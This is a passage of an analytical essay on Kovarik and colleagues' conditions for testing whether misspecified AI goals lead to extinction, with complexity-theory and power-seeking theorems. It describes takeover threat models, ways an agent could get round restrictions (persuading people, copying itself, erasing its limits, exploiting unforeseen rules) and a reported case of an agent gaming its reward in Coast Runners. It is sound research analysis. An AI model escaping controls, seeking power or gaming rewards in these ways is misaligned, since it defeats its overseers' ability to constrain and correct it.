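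So the objection depends on how often a misspecified goal would include a small but accurate concern for people. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes puts the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10 to 15%. In the commenter's example, an AI loses 1 point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses for itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion to spare them. But if a star in human hands were worth only 10 points to it, it would not give them one to live on.

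The commenter doubts that an AI which had seized power would have such a goal. Making an AI care about actual people, in a way that holds up under strong optimisation, would require considerable success in alignment, and that much success would probably have prevented the takeover. The AI might more easily come to care about something that only resembles people, such as crude simulations that constantly praise it. This brings the dispute back to A1, because the weight w protects people only if L measures their survival, and L is as hard to specify as anything else.

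### Is extinction the right outcome to study?

Literal extinction may therefore depend on matters that have little to do with Goodhart's law. One reader of the post announcing the paper called it an odd outcome to study because it depends on questions such as how likely aliens are to trade large sums for emulated human minds. A co-author replied that the method would be the same for other outcomes, and the discussion moved on to which outcome might be better to study.

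The reader suggested "catastrophic outcome", defined as a greater than 50% chance that AI kills more than a billion people, and noted that the standard term is "existential risk". The co-author rejected both terms. An accident could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in control of the future. Existential risk includes futures where humanity survives but does more harm than good, for example by spreading factory farming to other stars. The co-author wanted a narrower class of cases, in which a single misaligned AI takes over and does as it likes. He thought that would probably kill literally everyone, leaving aside questions such as negotiations with aliens. He also suggested "full loss-of-control to AIs", but did not settle on it.

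The result of a test could depend on whether the outcome is defined as extinction or loss of control. Redwood Research estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would cause literal extinction about a quarter of the time, while people lose control in every takeover by definition. Someone who accepted this estimate could reject the claim that takeover nearly always causes extinction but accept the same claim about loss of control. The estimate is conditional on a takeover and doesn't measure what share of all possible goals would lead to either outcome, so it doesn't test the hypothesis itself.

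The choice of which outcome counts as a catastrophe also affects what the model must contain. For literal extinction, it must distinguish a world with no survivors from a world with some. For a threshold of a billion deaths, it must include the number of deaths. For loss of control, it must represent who decides what happens, which may be the hardest of the three to define.

### Condition NC3: some outcomes must represent extinction

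Kovarik and colleagues keep literal extinction, and require the environment to allow outcomes that are meant to represent it. Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright, doesn't meet this requirement. Its states consist of the position and speed of the cart and the pole, none of which represents anyone's death. A superintelligent AI that controlled a real robot of this kind might find some way to kill people, but only through actions that the model doesn't contain.

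The boat-racing game Coast Runners doesn't qualify either, because a crash could at most represent the death of the boat's captain, not extinction. The strategy game Civilization comes closer, because it covers the whole history of human civilisation and some of its states could represent everyone's death. However, its designers made it to be fun, so it fails the accuracy aim as a model of AI risk.

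Adding a state called "extinct" to a simple model makes it satisfy NC3 but fail NC1, because the death of everyone becomes a basic element that the designer can name and penalise. Models built to study catastrophe can easily fail NC1 in this way. To prove anything about the catastrophic states, the modeller has to describe them formally, and the agent's designer can copy that description into the goal, whereas a real developer has no such description.

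### Whether the three conditions overlap

One condition can interfere with another. Kovarik and colleagues argue that none of the three is redundant, and for each one they describe a contrived world that fails it but meets the other two.

The world that fails NC1 is a perfect simulation of the real one, run on an imaginary computer with unlimited power, except that its people care only about the value of one variable. Everything in it can be taken apart and everyone can die, but the designer can state what people want in one line.

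The thought experiment for NC2 is a model of the whole Earth inside the shooting game Doom. Every living person controls a character and can talk to others nearby, and nothing in the game affects what people do outside it. The players want to have fun, which nobody can define formally, and all the characters can die. But the scenery is mostly inert, as in other shooting games.

The world that fails NC3 is a perfect simulation of a distant part of the universe. Its matter is as easy to take apart as ours, but it has no humans who could go extinct. It arguably meets NC1 only trivially, since a world without people contains little that could represent human concerns.

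| World | Human concepts not basic (NC1) | Almost everything alterable (NC2) | Extinction possible (NC3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Earth where people care about one variable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earth inside Doom | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distant region without humans | Yes | Yes | No |
| ImageNet | Yes | No | No |

The Earth inside Doom meets NC1 but not NC2, so NC1 does not imply NC2. The first three rows rule out every other implication between two conditions in the same way, and they also show that no two conditions together imply the third. ImageNet is a more ordinary example, but it shows only that a model can have non-primitive concepts without meeting the other two conditions.

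These worlds are deliberately artificial, and most of them fail the accuracy aim. They show that a modeller must check each condition separately, but provide little evidence of how often the conditions occur together in models that people use. Kovarik and colleagues also describe a world that meets all three conditions, a hypothetical model of the Earth built in Minecraft. It is still unsuitable for testing their argument because the agent has none of the ways around restrictions that the fourth premise describes.

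## Why the model must let restrictions on the agent fail

The hypothetical Earth built in Minecraft meets the first three conditions, but an agent with a terrible goal does no harm there if its designers can reliably stop it from acting on that goal. The argument's fourth premise, A4, is that designers can't reliably do this in the real world.

### Premise A4: restrictions fail by default

Kovarik and colleagues see two ways to prevent a powerful agent from doing harm. People can give it exactly the right goal, which premise A1 rules out, or they can restrict what it does. According to A4, restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, because the real world offers ample ways round them. The paper considers four of these ways and leaves any others aside, so the whole argument has the form

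A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ (A4.1 ∨ A4.2 ∨ A4.3 ∨ A4.4),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate A4 with a hypothetical robot that gives useful answers to hard questions but is known to seek power. Its owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might persuade a person to act for it outside the circle (A4.1), build a second robot that the order doesn't mention (A4.2), rub out the chalk (A4.3), or do something its owners never thought of (A4.4).

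The argument needs A4 because A2 only covers an agent's incentives "in the absence of additional constraints". An agent might score 10 on its proxy by doing its job and 100 by dismantling its surroundings, which kills everyone. If the modeller deletes the action "dismantle", the agent does its job, and no goal can lead to extinction. This result follows from the deletion alone, so it is no evidence that anyone could enforce a ban on dismantling.

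Now suppose the modeller keeps the action but puts it behind a lock, and opening the lock loses the agent c points. The agent opens the lock if 100 − c is more than 10, so the restriction fails when c is 50 and holds when c is 95. The model can produce either result, as a test must, provided that the modeller chooses c by trying to describe the world. Setting c to 0 would assume that the restriction fails, just as deleting the action assumes that it holds.

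Condition NC4 requires at least one of four features through which a restriction could fail. One is enough to support the premise, since an "or" statement is true if any part of it is true, but refuting the premise requires every part to be false. For example, if the agent in a model can copy itself but has nobody to persuade, the model might show that restrictions survive copying, but not that they survive persuasion.

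### Other agents that react flexibly (NC4.1)

A restriction on one agent leaves everyone else free to act. NC4.1 therefore requires the model to include other agents, or powerful optimisation processes, that react flexibly to the agent's actions or to other changes. Examples include governments, companies and impersonal forces such as economic pressure.

Kovarik and colleagues apply this condition to two games. Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate with each other, contains other agents when played against smart people, but no powerful optimisation processes. It meets the condition because either is enough. The Sims, a computer game that simulates daily life, has neither, because its characters are too inflexible. A perfect simulation of the world without people would have no other agents, though natural evolution arguably counts as a powerful optimisation process.

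"Flexibly" is a matter of degree. In a Markov decision process, a modeller can include any character with a fixed rule of behaviour in the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). The rule can be as simple as waving back when greeted or as complex as a complete description of how a person would answer any request. So the mathematics doesn't determine when a character is flexible enough. The modeller has to ask whether the agent could use the character to reach outcomes it can't reach alone.

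### Copies of the agent (NC4.2)

Many restrictions apply to a particular agent. If a rule allows an agent ten actions a day and the agent makes 99 copies of itself, the group can take 1,000 actions a day without any member breaking the rule. NC4.2 requires that the agent can create such copies. This is narrower than A4.2, the premise it comes from, which also covers tools and successors of a different design. A model where the agent can build a different kind of helper but can't copy itself would fail NC4.2 as worded, although it could represent much of what A4.2 describes.

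Kovarik and colleagues give two examples that meet the condition. One is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. Nobody makes moves after the start, so an "agent" can only be a pattern of cells. In 2013 Dave Greene built a pattern that makes a complete copy of itself, including its instructions.

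The other example is Core War, a 1984 programming game that *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used to study how competing programs evolve. Players write short programs, called warriors, that run in a shared memory of typically 8,000 cells. Each cell holds an instruction that any warrior can read, overwrite or execute. Some warriors copy their own code around the memory, and others scatter an instruction that ends any process that executes it. According to the rules in *CodeClash* (2025), a warrior can start extra processes and is out of the game only when all its processes have ended.

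### Limits inside the environment (NC4.3)

NC4.3 requires every constraint on the agent's actions to exist entirely within the environment, where the agent could in principle affect it. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with simple thought experiments about a utility-maximising AI, which implicitly place the definition of the utility function outside the universe, where nothing can tamper with it.

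The condition is part of embedded agency, the study of agents that belong to the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those of everything else. In Core War, for example, a warrior is made of the same kind of instructions as the rest of the memory, and a rival can overwrite it.

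AIXI, the standard mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, lacks these marks. It chooses actions by their expected reward across all computable environments. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe it as an agent that believes it acts on its environment from outside, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent like AIXI assumes that one program describes the agent and another the environment, while an embedded agent assumes that a single program describes both.

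Merging the two programs is difficult. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations together. They prove that it can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats the agent's last action. The proof uses a worst-case sequence of actions that the agent might never choose, so it doesn't show how the agent would behave in practice.

An agent that believes it is embedded doesn't satisfy NC4.3 either, if the modeller still prevents it from affecting its limits. A model by Orseau and Ring goes much further by making the agent only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

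### Dynamics the designer does not know (NC4.4)

Designers can only guard against what they foresee, so NC4.4 requires that the environment allow for dynamics that the agent's designer did not know about. The example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners, which appeared earlier as a model without extinction outcomes. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that researchers trained an agent on the game, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race.

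Kovarik and colleagues say that Coast Runners meets the condition only to a limited degree, and the case has two weaknesses. First, the researchers overlooked a consequence of the scoring that they could have worked out from the layout of the targets, whereas in the real world some of the basic laws may also be unknown. Second, the boat did not get round a restriction, because nobody had forbidden it to circle. DeepMind (2020) treats the case as a fault in the reward, in which points meant to help the agent learn changed which policy was optimal. The case therefore illustrates A1 at least as well as it illustrates this condition.

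Whether a model meets NC4.4 depends on who designs the agent. The same game can meet the condition if the designer is new to it, but not if the designer knows every rule. A model also fails the condition if the modeller excludes the use of bugs as cheating.

### Whether each feature can occur alone

Kovarik and colleagues argue that none of the four features is redundant, because each can occur without the others. Each of their examples adds one feature to a simple simulated world whose rules the designer knows.

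| World | Flexible agents (NC4.1) | Copies (NC4.2) | Limits inside (NC4.3) | Unknown dynamics (NC4.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game whose other characters behave as people would | Yes | No | No | No |
| Game with an added action "copy self" | No | Yes | No | No |
| Game of Life, with an agent pattern too small to copy itself | No | No | Yes | No |
| Game with an important rule kept secret from the agent's designer | No | No | No | Yes |

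The paper's other example of embeddedness without copying, a version of Core War that bans the agent from copying itself, is less convincing. If the referee imposes the ban, the limit comes from outside the environment, which NC4.3 excludes. The small pattern in the Game of Life doesn't have this problem because it can't copy itself whatever the rules allow.

But the "No" under unknown dynamics in that row depends on a strict reading of the term. Conway wrote the rules of the Game of Life and still conjectured that no pattern could grow forever. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved him wrong within the year. If unforeseen consequences count as unknown dynamics, the Game of Life meets NC4.4, and so does almost any game complex enough to surprise its designer, probably including the Minecraft Earth. The "No" is right if only unknown rules count, or if the board is small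 enough for the designer to work out everything that could happen on it.

Whether the Minecraft Earth fails NC4 also depends on who lives there. Kovarik and colleagues count the Earth inside Doom as meeting NC4 because an agent can convince the game's human players to act on its behalf. The people in the Minecraft Earth must therefore be as inflexible as characters in The Sims, or the agent could convince them too.

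### "By default" and "sufficiently powerful"

A critic could object that A4 is true only because of how it is worded. If "sufficiently powerful" means "powerful enough to circumvent the restriction", the premise is empty, and because A4 says "by default", a restriction that holds doesn't count against it. A model with all four features would then show that restrictions can fail, which few people would dispute.

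The premise has content if power is measured independently of the restriction, which answers part of this objection. In the lock example, the agent opens the lock if the cost is below 90. If an agent with power p can open it at a cost of 1,000/p, the lock holds until p is about 11 and fails above that. If the cost is instead 95 + 1,000/p, greater power still lowers the cost, but never below 95, so the lock holds against every agent. The premise about "sufficiently powerful" agents therefore rules out restrictions of the second kind, and a model can test whether they exist.

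This answer still allows each restriction to have its own breaking point, with no single level of power that defeats them all. The post *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* makes the same distinction for misspecified goals, and results from the programming game Core War illustrate it. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to evolve programs called warriors, each against a single opponent. For 283 of 294 human-written programs (96%), at least one of these warriors won or tied, but a typical warrior defeated only about 28% of the 294. Warriors evolved against a growing list of past opponents became more general, which suggests that the gap between combined and individual results depends on how the attacker was trained. These figures are only an illustration, because Core War programs are rivals, not restrictions.

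The phrase "by default" is harder to defend. It could mean that restrictions fail unless somebody takes special care, in which case A4 doesn't apply to carefully designed restrictions. Or it could mean that most restrictions fail, which requires a list of the restrictions people might use and how likely they are to use each one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had acted outside the intended bounds of a test, but a single incident like this shows that restrictions can fail without showing how often they do.

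### What a model would have to measure

To show more than the possibility of failure, a model needs a scale of power and a stated range of restrictions, and it must give the share of those restrictions that fail at each level of power. It must also include how the chance of failure changes over time. If a restriction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each day, independently of other days, the chance that it fails at least once in ten years is about 97%. If its operators learn fast enough to halve the daily chance every day, the total chance never exceeds 0.2%. The restriction is equally likely to fail on the first day in both cases, so a model that covers only one day cannot distinguish them.

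The protection gained from using several restrictions at once depends on whether they fail together. Two restrictions that each fail 1% of the time will both fail once in 10,000 trials if they are independent, but once in 100 if they always fail together. NC4.3 matters here because restrictions inside the environment can share parts, such as a power supply or a supervisor. A modeller who gives each restriction a separate failure probability is assuming that they fail independently.

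The model should also measure how much useful work the agent can still do. A robot that can neither move nor communicate may be safe, but it can't give its owners the answers they want, and any answer would influence the people who read it. A4 would be false in a trivial sense if the only restrictions that held made the agent useless. For a developer, the important quantity is the maximum useful work that an agent of a given power can do under a restriction that still holds.

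## How each condition makes a model harder to solve

A model can have every feature that an argument relies on and still be too complicated for anyone to prove what an agent would do in it. Kovarik and colleagues therefore add the condition that the model be formally solvable, which they label FS. A model meets this condition if, for a set of goals that people might give an agent, an outstanding team of experts could find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is near-optimal. Toy problems, simple Markov decision processes and some variants of poker are formally solvable, but the real world and a Newtonian simulation of it are not.

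Failing FS is less serious than failing the other conditions. If a model fails only FS, researchers can still train agents in it and watch what they do. But according to Kovarik and colleagues, they lose the ability to make rigorous theoretical arguments. This matters because the limit version of the hypothesis is about extreme optimisation. Even if a thousand trained agents all leave the people in a model alive, training may have missed a higher-scoring strategy that kills those people.

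Kovarik and colleagues suspect that the other conditions make FS hard to meet. Each seems to add complexity, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to solve. They suggest that extinction risk from AI might then be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not it is real. To judge this, we need to know how large a model people can solve and how much complexity each condition adds.

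### How large a solved model can be

Kovarik and colleagues cite heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player variant of poker with fixed bet sizes and a fixed number of raises. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially" solved it. The game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ possible states. Players can't see each other's cards, so they can't tell many of these states apart, and a strategy needs only one rule for each group of indistinguishable states. There are 3.19 × 10¹⁴ of these groups, or decision points. Removing symmetries, such as hands that differ only in their suits, leaves 1.38 × 10¹³.

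Their program repeatedly played against itself. At each decision point it kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual choices, and favoured the actions with positive totals. The run took 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, which is about 900 years on a single core. A standard version of the method would have needed 262 terabytes of storage, but compression and other space-saving measures reduced this to 10.9.

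FS also requires a proof that the strategy is near-optimal. Bowling and colleagues calculated that, against the opponent best able to exploit it, their strategy would lose 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game compared with perfect play. Someone who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million games, and luck could still hide a difference of that size.

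Seventeen years earlier, Koller and Pfeffer had written that nobody was close to solving full-scale poker and that probably nobody ever would. Better algorithms did much to prove them wrong. An early method listed every deterministic strategy, but even Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10⁸⁶ of them. Later methods work with the decision points directly. The largest solved version of poker had about 4 million decision points in 2005 and 38 billion in 2012, with symmetries removed. So whether a model meets FS can change over time, and the number of possible strategies is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve.

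### A board whose squares can be destroyed

In a small example, an agent stands on a board of 5 by 5 squares. At each step it can move in one of four directions or act on the square where it stands. If nothing on the board can change, the model has 25 states, one for each square, and a computer solves it instantly.

This model is a Markov decision process. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that finding an optimal policy for such a process is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

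NC2 requires that the agent can alter almost everything. If each of the 25 squares can be intact or destroyed, there are 2²⁵ patterns for each of the agent's 25 positions, or about 840 million states. Storing one four-byte number for each state takes 3.4 gigabytes, so a laptop can still solve the model. But each extra square more than doubles the number of states, and a 6 by 6 board has 2.5 trillion.

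This growth is consistent with the result about P, because the input there is a table listing every state. A modeller would describe the board in a few lines instead of writing out 840 million rows. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* considers such short descriptions. For very succinct ones, the worst-case time to compute an optimal policy provably grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the description.

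NC3, which requires some states to represent extinction, adds almost nothing to the model's size. We can count every pattern with fewer than five intact squares as extinction without adding any states.

### Other agents and copies

A second agent can stand on any of the 25 squares, which raises the total to about 21 billion states. The second agent's behaviour affects how hard the model is to solve more than the number of states does. If the agent follows a fixed rule, or if a single controller moves both agents, the model is still a Markov decision process.

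If the second agent chooses its own strategy, as NC4.1 suggests it should, the model is a game. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as two-player poker, every equilibrium has the same expected result, and an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the size of the game.

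When the players' interests are not directly opposed, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but finding it may require following an exponentially long path. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems or proved that none exists.

People and an AI would rarely have exactly opposite interests, so this harder case is usually the relevant one. It also makes FS ambiguous. Suppose two agents each score 10 if both go left, 1 if both go right and 0 if they go different ways. Going left together and going right together are both equilibria. Each agent's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so "near-optimal" is undefined until the modeller specifies that expectation.

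Planning for agents that share a goal can be even harder if they have different information. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete when there are fewer steps than states. NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. It is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. The result holds even for two agents whose combined observations reveal the state exactly.

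Part of the reason is that each agent must act on its own history of observations. If an agent sees one of two signals after each step and chooses between two actions, then over five steps it can face 31 histories, so it has 2³¹, or about 2 billion, possible policies. Over ten steps it has about 10³⁰⁸. A large number of strategies need not make a problem hard, as Leduc hold'em shows, but Bernstein and colleagues have proved that no method can avoid the difficulty in every case here.

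NC4.2 requires that the agent can copy itself, so the number of agents can vary. If the copies are identical and each square holds at most one, every square is either occupied or empty, and there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ states. The number of actions also grows, because with an agent on every square and five actions each, a controller chooses among 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) combinations at every step. Copies that share all their information can be treated as one agent with many bodies, but if they lose contact with each other, they face the harder problem that Bernstein and colleagues studied.

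| Model | States on a 5 by 5 board | States on a 6 by 6 board |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, fixed squares | 25 | 36 |
| One agent, destructible squares | 8.4 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Two agents, destructible squares | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 8.9 × 10¹³ |
| Any number of copies, destructible squares | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10²¹ |

The smaller board with copies has fewer states than heads-up limit poker, but the larger one has about 15,000 times as many.

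### Goals defined over patterns

If a goal depends only on where a single agent stands, and each of the 25 squares is either good or bad, there are 2²⁵ possible goals, or about 34 million. NC1 requires that human concepts are not basic elements of the model, so suppose the true objective depends on the whole pattern of intact squares, much as whether a photograph shows a dog depends on the whole pattern of pixels. There are also 2²⁵ such patterns, and each can be good or bad, so the number of possible goals is 2 to the power of 33,554,432, which has about 10 million digits.

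This adds no states, and solving the model for one such goal takes about as long as before, if someone can state the goal. But FS covers a set of goals, and a hypothesis about "virtually any" goal covers far too many to solve one at a time. Nearly all of these goals also have descriptions too long to write down, since fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them can be described in 1,000 bits or less. A modeller can restrict the set to goals that people might realistically specify, but then has to say which goals those are.

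### Hidden rules

Suppose that one square is secretly faulty, and destroying it destroys the entire board. An agent that doesn't know which square it is has to act on a belief, which gives each of the 25 squares a probability of being the faulty one. The probabilities can be any that add up to 1, so infinitely many beliefs are possible. Even if we allow only whole percentages, there are about 2.6 × 10²⁵.

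Modellers call this a partially observable Markov decision process. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. Most researchers believe, but nobody has proved, that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Even unlimited computation beforehand probably wouldn't help, because the agent would still need too much time or memory while acting.

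Without a limit on the number of steps, some questions become undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for the question of whether any policy achieves a given value. Another undecidable problem, in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020), is whether an agent that observes nothing can bring the probability of reaching a particular state as close to 1 as it likes. If that state represents extinction, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the agent can make extinction practically certain.

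FS requires only near-optimal strategies, and whether an algorithm can always find one depends on discounting. Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximate solutions when the agent counts early and late rewards equally. But if each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, all rewards after the first 66 steps are worth less than 0.01 in total, so a policy that is optimal for the first 66 steps is within 0.01 of the best possible. An algorithm can always find such a policy, although the number of possible histories may make this impractical.

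NC4.4 does not necessarily add any of these difficulties. It requires dynamics that the agent's designer doesn't know, but the agent and the person analysing the model may both know them. If they know which square is faulty, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process again. The extra complexity comes from hiding the rule from the agent. Even then, the standard mathematics assumes that the agent starts with a complete list of possible rules and their probabilities, so it doesn't represent a rule that nobody has thought of.

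### Agents made of the same cells as their environment

NC4.3 requires that limits on the agent exist inside the environment, as they do in Conway's Game of Life, where the agent is a pattern of cells. On a 5 by 5 board, you can find out what happens by running all 2²⁵ (33,554,432) starting patterns. Each run must begin to repeat within that many steps, because the board has no other patterns.

On an unlimited board, no such search is possible. Patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. An algorithm that could determine whether every starting pattern eventually dies out could therefore also determine whether every computer program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The question is undecidable even though the game has no hidden information, no chance and only a few rules.

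But people can still prove things about particular patterns. For example, a square block of four live cells on an otherwise empty board never changes, and computing one step is enough to prove it.

### What worst-case results leave open

Kovarik and colleagues say informally that each condition generally makes a model harder to analyse. They add that none of the examples they use to separate the conditions meets FS. That is suggestive, but many of those examples simulate whole worlds and were not chosen for being small. They do not prove a lower bound, which would be a theorem that every model meeting the conditions has at least a certain size or takes at least a certain time to solve. Such a theorem would first need a precise definition of that class of models, and the conditions are stated only in words.

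The known complexity results don't supply this lower bound. They describe how difficulty grows across an infinite family of problems, and the hard cases may have little in common with the models we want. Bernstein and colleagues proved their result by turning a puzzle about tiling an enormous board into a problem for two agents. Each agent learns a different location and must say which tile belongs there, and the agents succeed only if their answers fit a single consistent tiling. A model of AI risk need not contain anything like this puzzle, though nobody has shown that an informative model could avoid such puzzles.

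A particular model can be much easier to solve than the worst case. Suppose the agent on the board with a faulty square starts out believing that every square is equally likely to be faulty, and can inspect squares reliably. The squares it hasn't ruled out are always equally likely, so its belief depends only on the set of those squares. There are at most 34 million such sets, instead of 2.6 × 10²⁵ beliefs.

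Researchers have found more general assumptions that help. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) assumes that the hidden state can be guessed from the latest observation with probability at least ρ of being right, whatever the state. If ρ is one half, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is less than 0.1%. A planner therefore only has to track when the last correct guess probably occurred and what has happened since. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) reached a similar result under a stricter assumption. *Revelations* (2024) identifies decidable classes of partially observable problems with no time limit, though these classes lie close to undecidable ones.

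These improvements have limits. A quasipolynomial method takes roughly n to the power of log n steps on a problem of size n. For n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰ steps, far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ of an exponential method but still too many to compute. The time also grows exponentially with 1/ρ. The hidden rules that matter most for NC4.4 leave no trace until someone triggers them. Until then, guessing the rule from the latest observation is no better than guessing blindly among the possible rules, so ρ may be very small.

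Restricting the agent to small policies also helps only somewhat. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP is the class of problems whose answers can be checked quickly by a machine that compares probabilities in a single step. The class lies within PSPACE, but nobody expects to find a polynomial-time algorithm for its complete problems.

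Modellers can also merge states that don't need to be distinguished. If the agent can destroy any square from anywhere, and only the number of intact squares affects its score, 26 states are enough. But under NC1 people may care which squares survive, and then merging these states discards the information that defines the true objective. Using symmetry helps less here. It reduced the poker calculation by a factor of about 23, but a square board has only eight rotations and reflections, and most of them can't be used if the goal treats one corner differently from the others.

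A problem can also be easy in theory but infeasible in practice. Solving Markov decision processes is in P, but the larger board with copies has 4.7 × 10²¹ states, too many to list. The complexity class doesn't determine how much time and memory the best available method would need for a single board of fixed size, which is what matters in practice.

### Proofs that don't require a solution

We can sometimes prove useful things about a model without solving it, so Kovarik and colleagues go too far if they mean that a model must be solvable first. Suppose we can describe one strategy that scores at least 100 on the proxy, and prove that no strategy that leaves people alive scores more than 90. Then every strategy that scores less than 10 points below the best possible score kills everyone. We can know this without finding the best strategy or its score.

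The hard part is proving the limit of 90, because it must hold for every strategy that spares people. In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) developed a method for a related task, proving that every policy has at most a given probability of reaching a bad state. They replace the model with a simpler one in which this probability is at least as high. If the simpler model is safe enough, so is the original. If it isn't, they add detail and try again. The general problem is undecidable, so the method can't settle every case.

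Other theorems cover many environments at once. Suppose that for every policy π, its value under the true objective, V_G(π), differs from its value under the proxy, V_M(π), by at most ε. Let π_M be the best policy for the proxy and π_G the best for the true objective. Then

V_G(π_M) ≥ V_M(π_M) − ε ≥ V_M(π_G) − ε ≥ V_G(π_G) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the assumption, and the middle one holds because π_M is the best policy for the proxy. If ε is 3 on a scale of 100, perfect optimisation of the proxy loses at most 6 points of true value. The proof doesn't depend on the number of states, so it applies to a board of 25 squares, an undecidable model and the real world. Theorems about how much information a safe objective needs can also be proved without solving the environment.

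To rely on such a theorem, we instead need a reason to believe its assumption, which here is that the proxy is accurate for every available policy, including those nobody has imagined. Testing the proxy on ordinary behaviour doesn't establish this, and premise A1 is a reason to doubt that any proxy people write down would be that accurate.

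## Theorems about seeking resources and power

Premise A2, that a misspecified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, comes from an older idea called instrumental convergence, which several researchers have tried to turn into theorems.

### The informal thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and gather resources, whatever their designers built them to do. For example, a system that cares only about the number of paperclips has a reason to survive, because it expects fewer paperclips if someone destroys it. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range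 of final goals in a wide range of situations.

That conclusion doesn't follow automatically. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal realisation: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

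Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would pursue resources or power to the point of catastrophe, which is a much stronger claim than that they would be useful to it.

### A universe divided into regions

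Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into n regions, where each region i has a state sᵢ. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region. It also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include energy and matter, but also technology that converts one resource into another, or a spacecraft the agent needs to affect distant regions.

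The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state, U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), and the agent follows a strategy that maximises U. Regions influence each other only through the shared pool. The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value in every state of that region.

The theorems concern what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a strategy within one region that never uses up resources and at some point produces new ones. The paper's example is solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose a cheap lunch is available in some region and the agent can fit it in alongside its plans elsewhere.

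1. If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from it.
2. Let u be the most utility the agent can get elsewhere without resources from the region. If the cheap lunch pays for a strategy elsewhere that is worth more than u, and the agent is indifferent to the region, every optimal strategy extracts resources from it.
3. Suppose the agent does care about the region, and its best and worst states differ by Δ in utility. If the strategy elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ, every optimal strategy still extracts resources.

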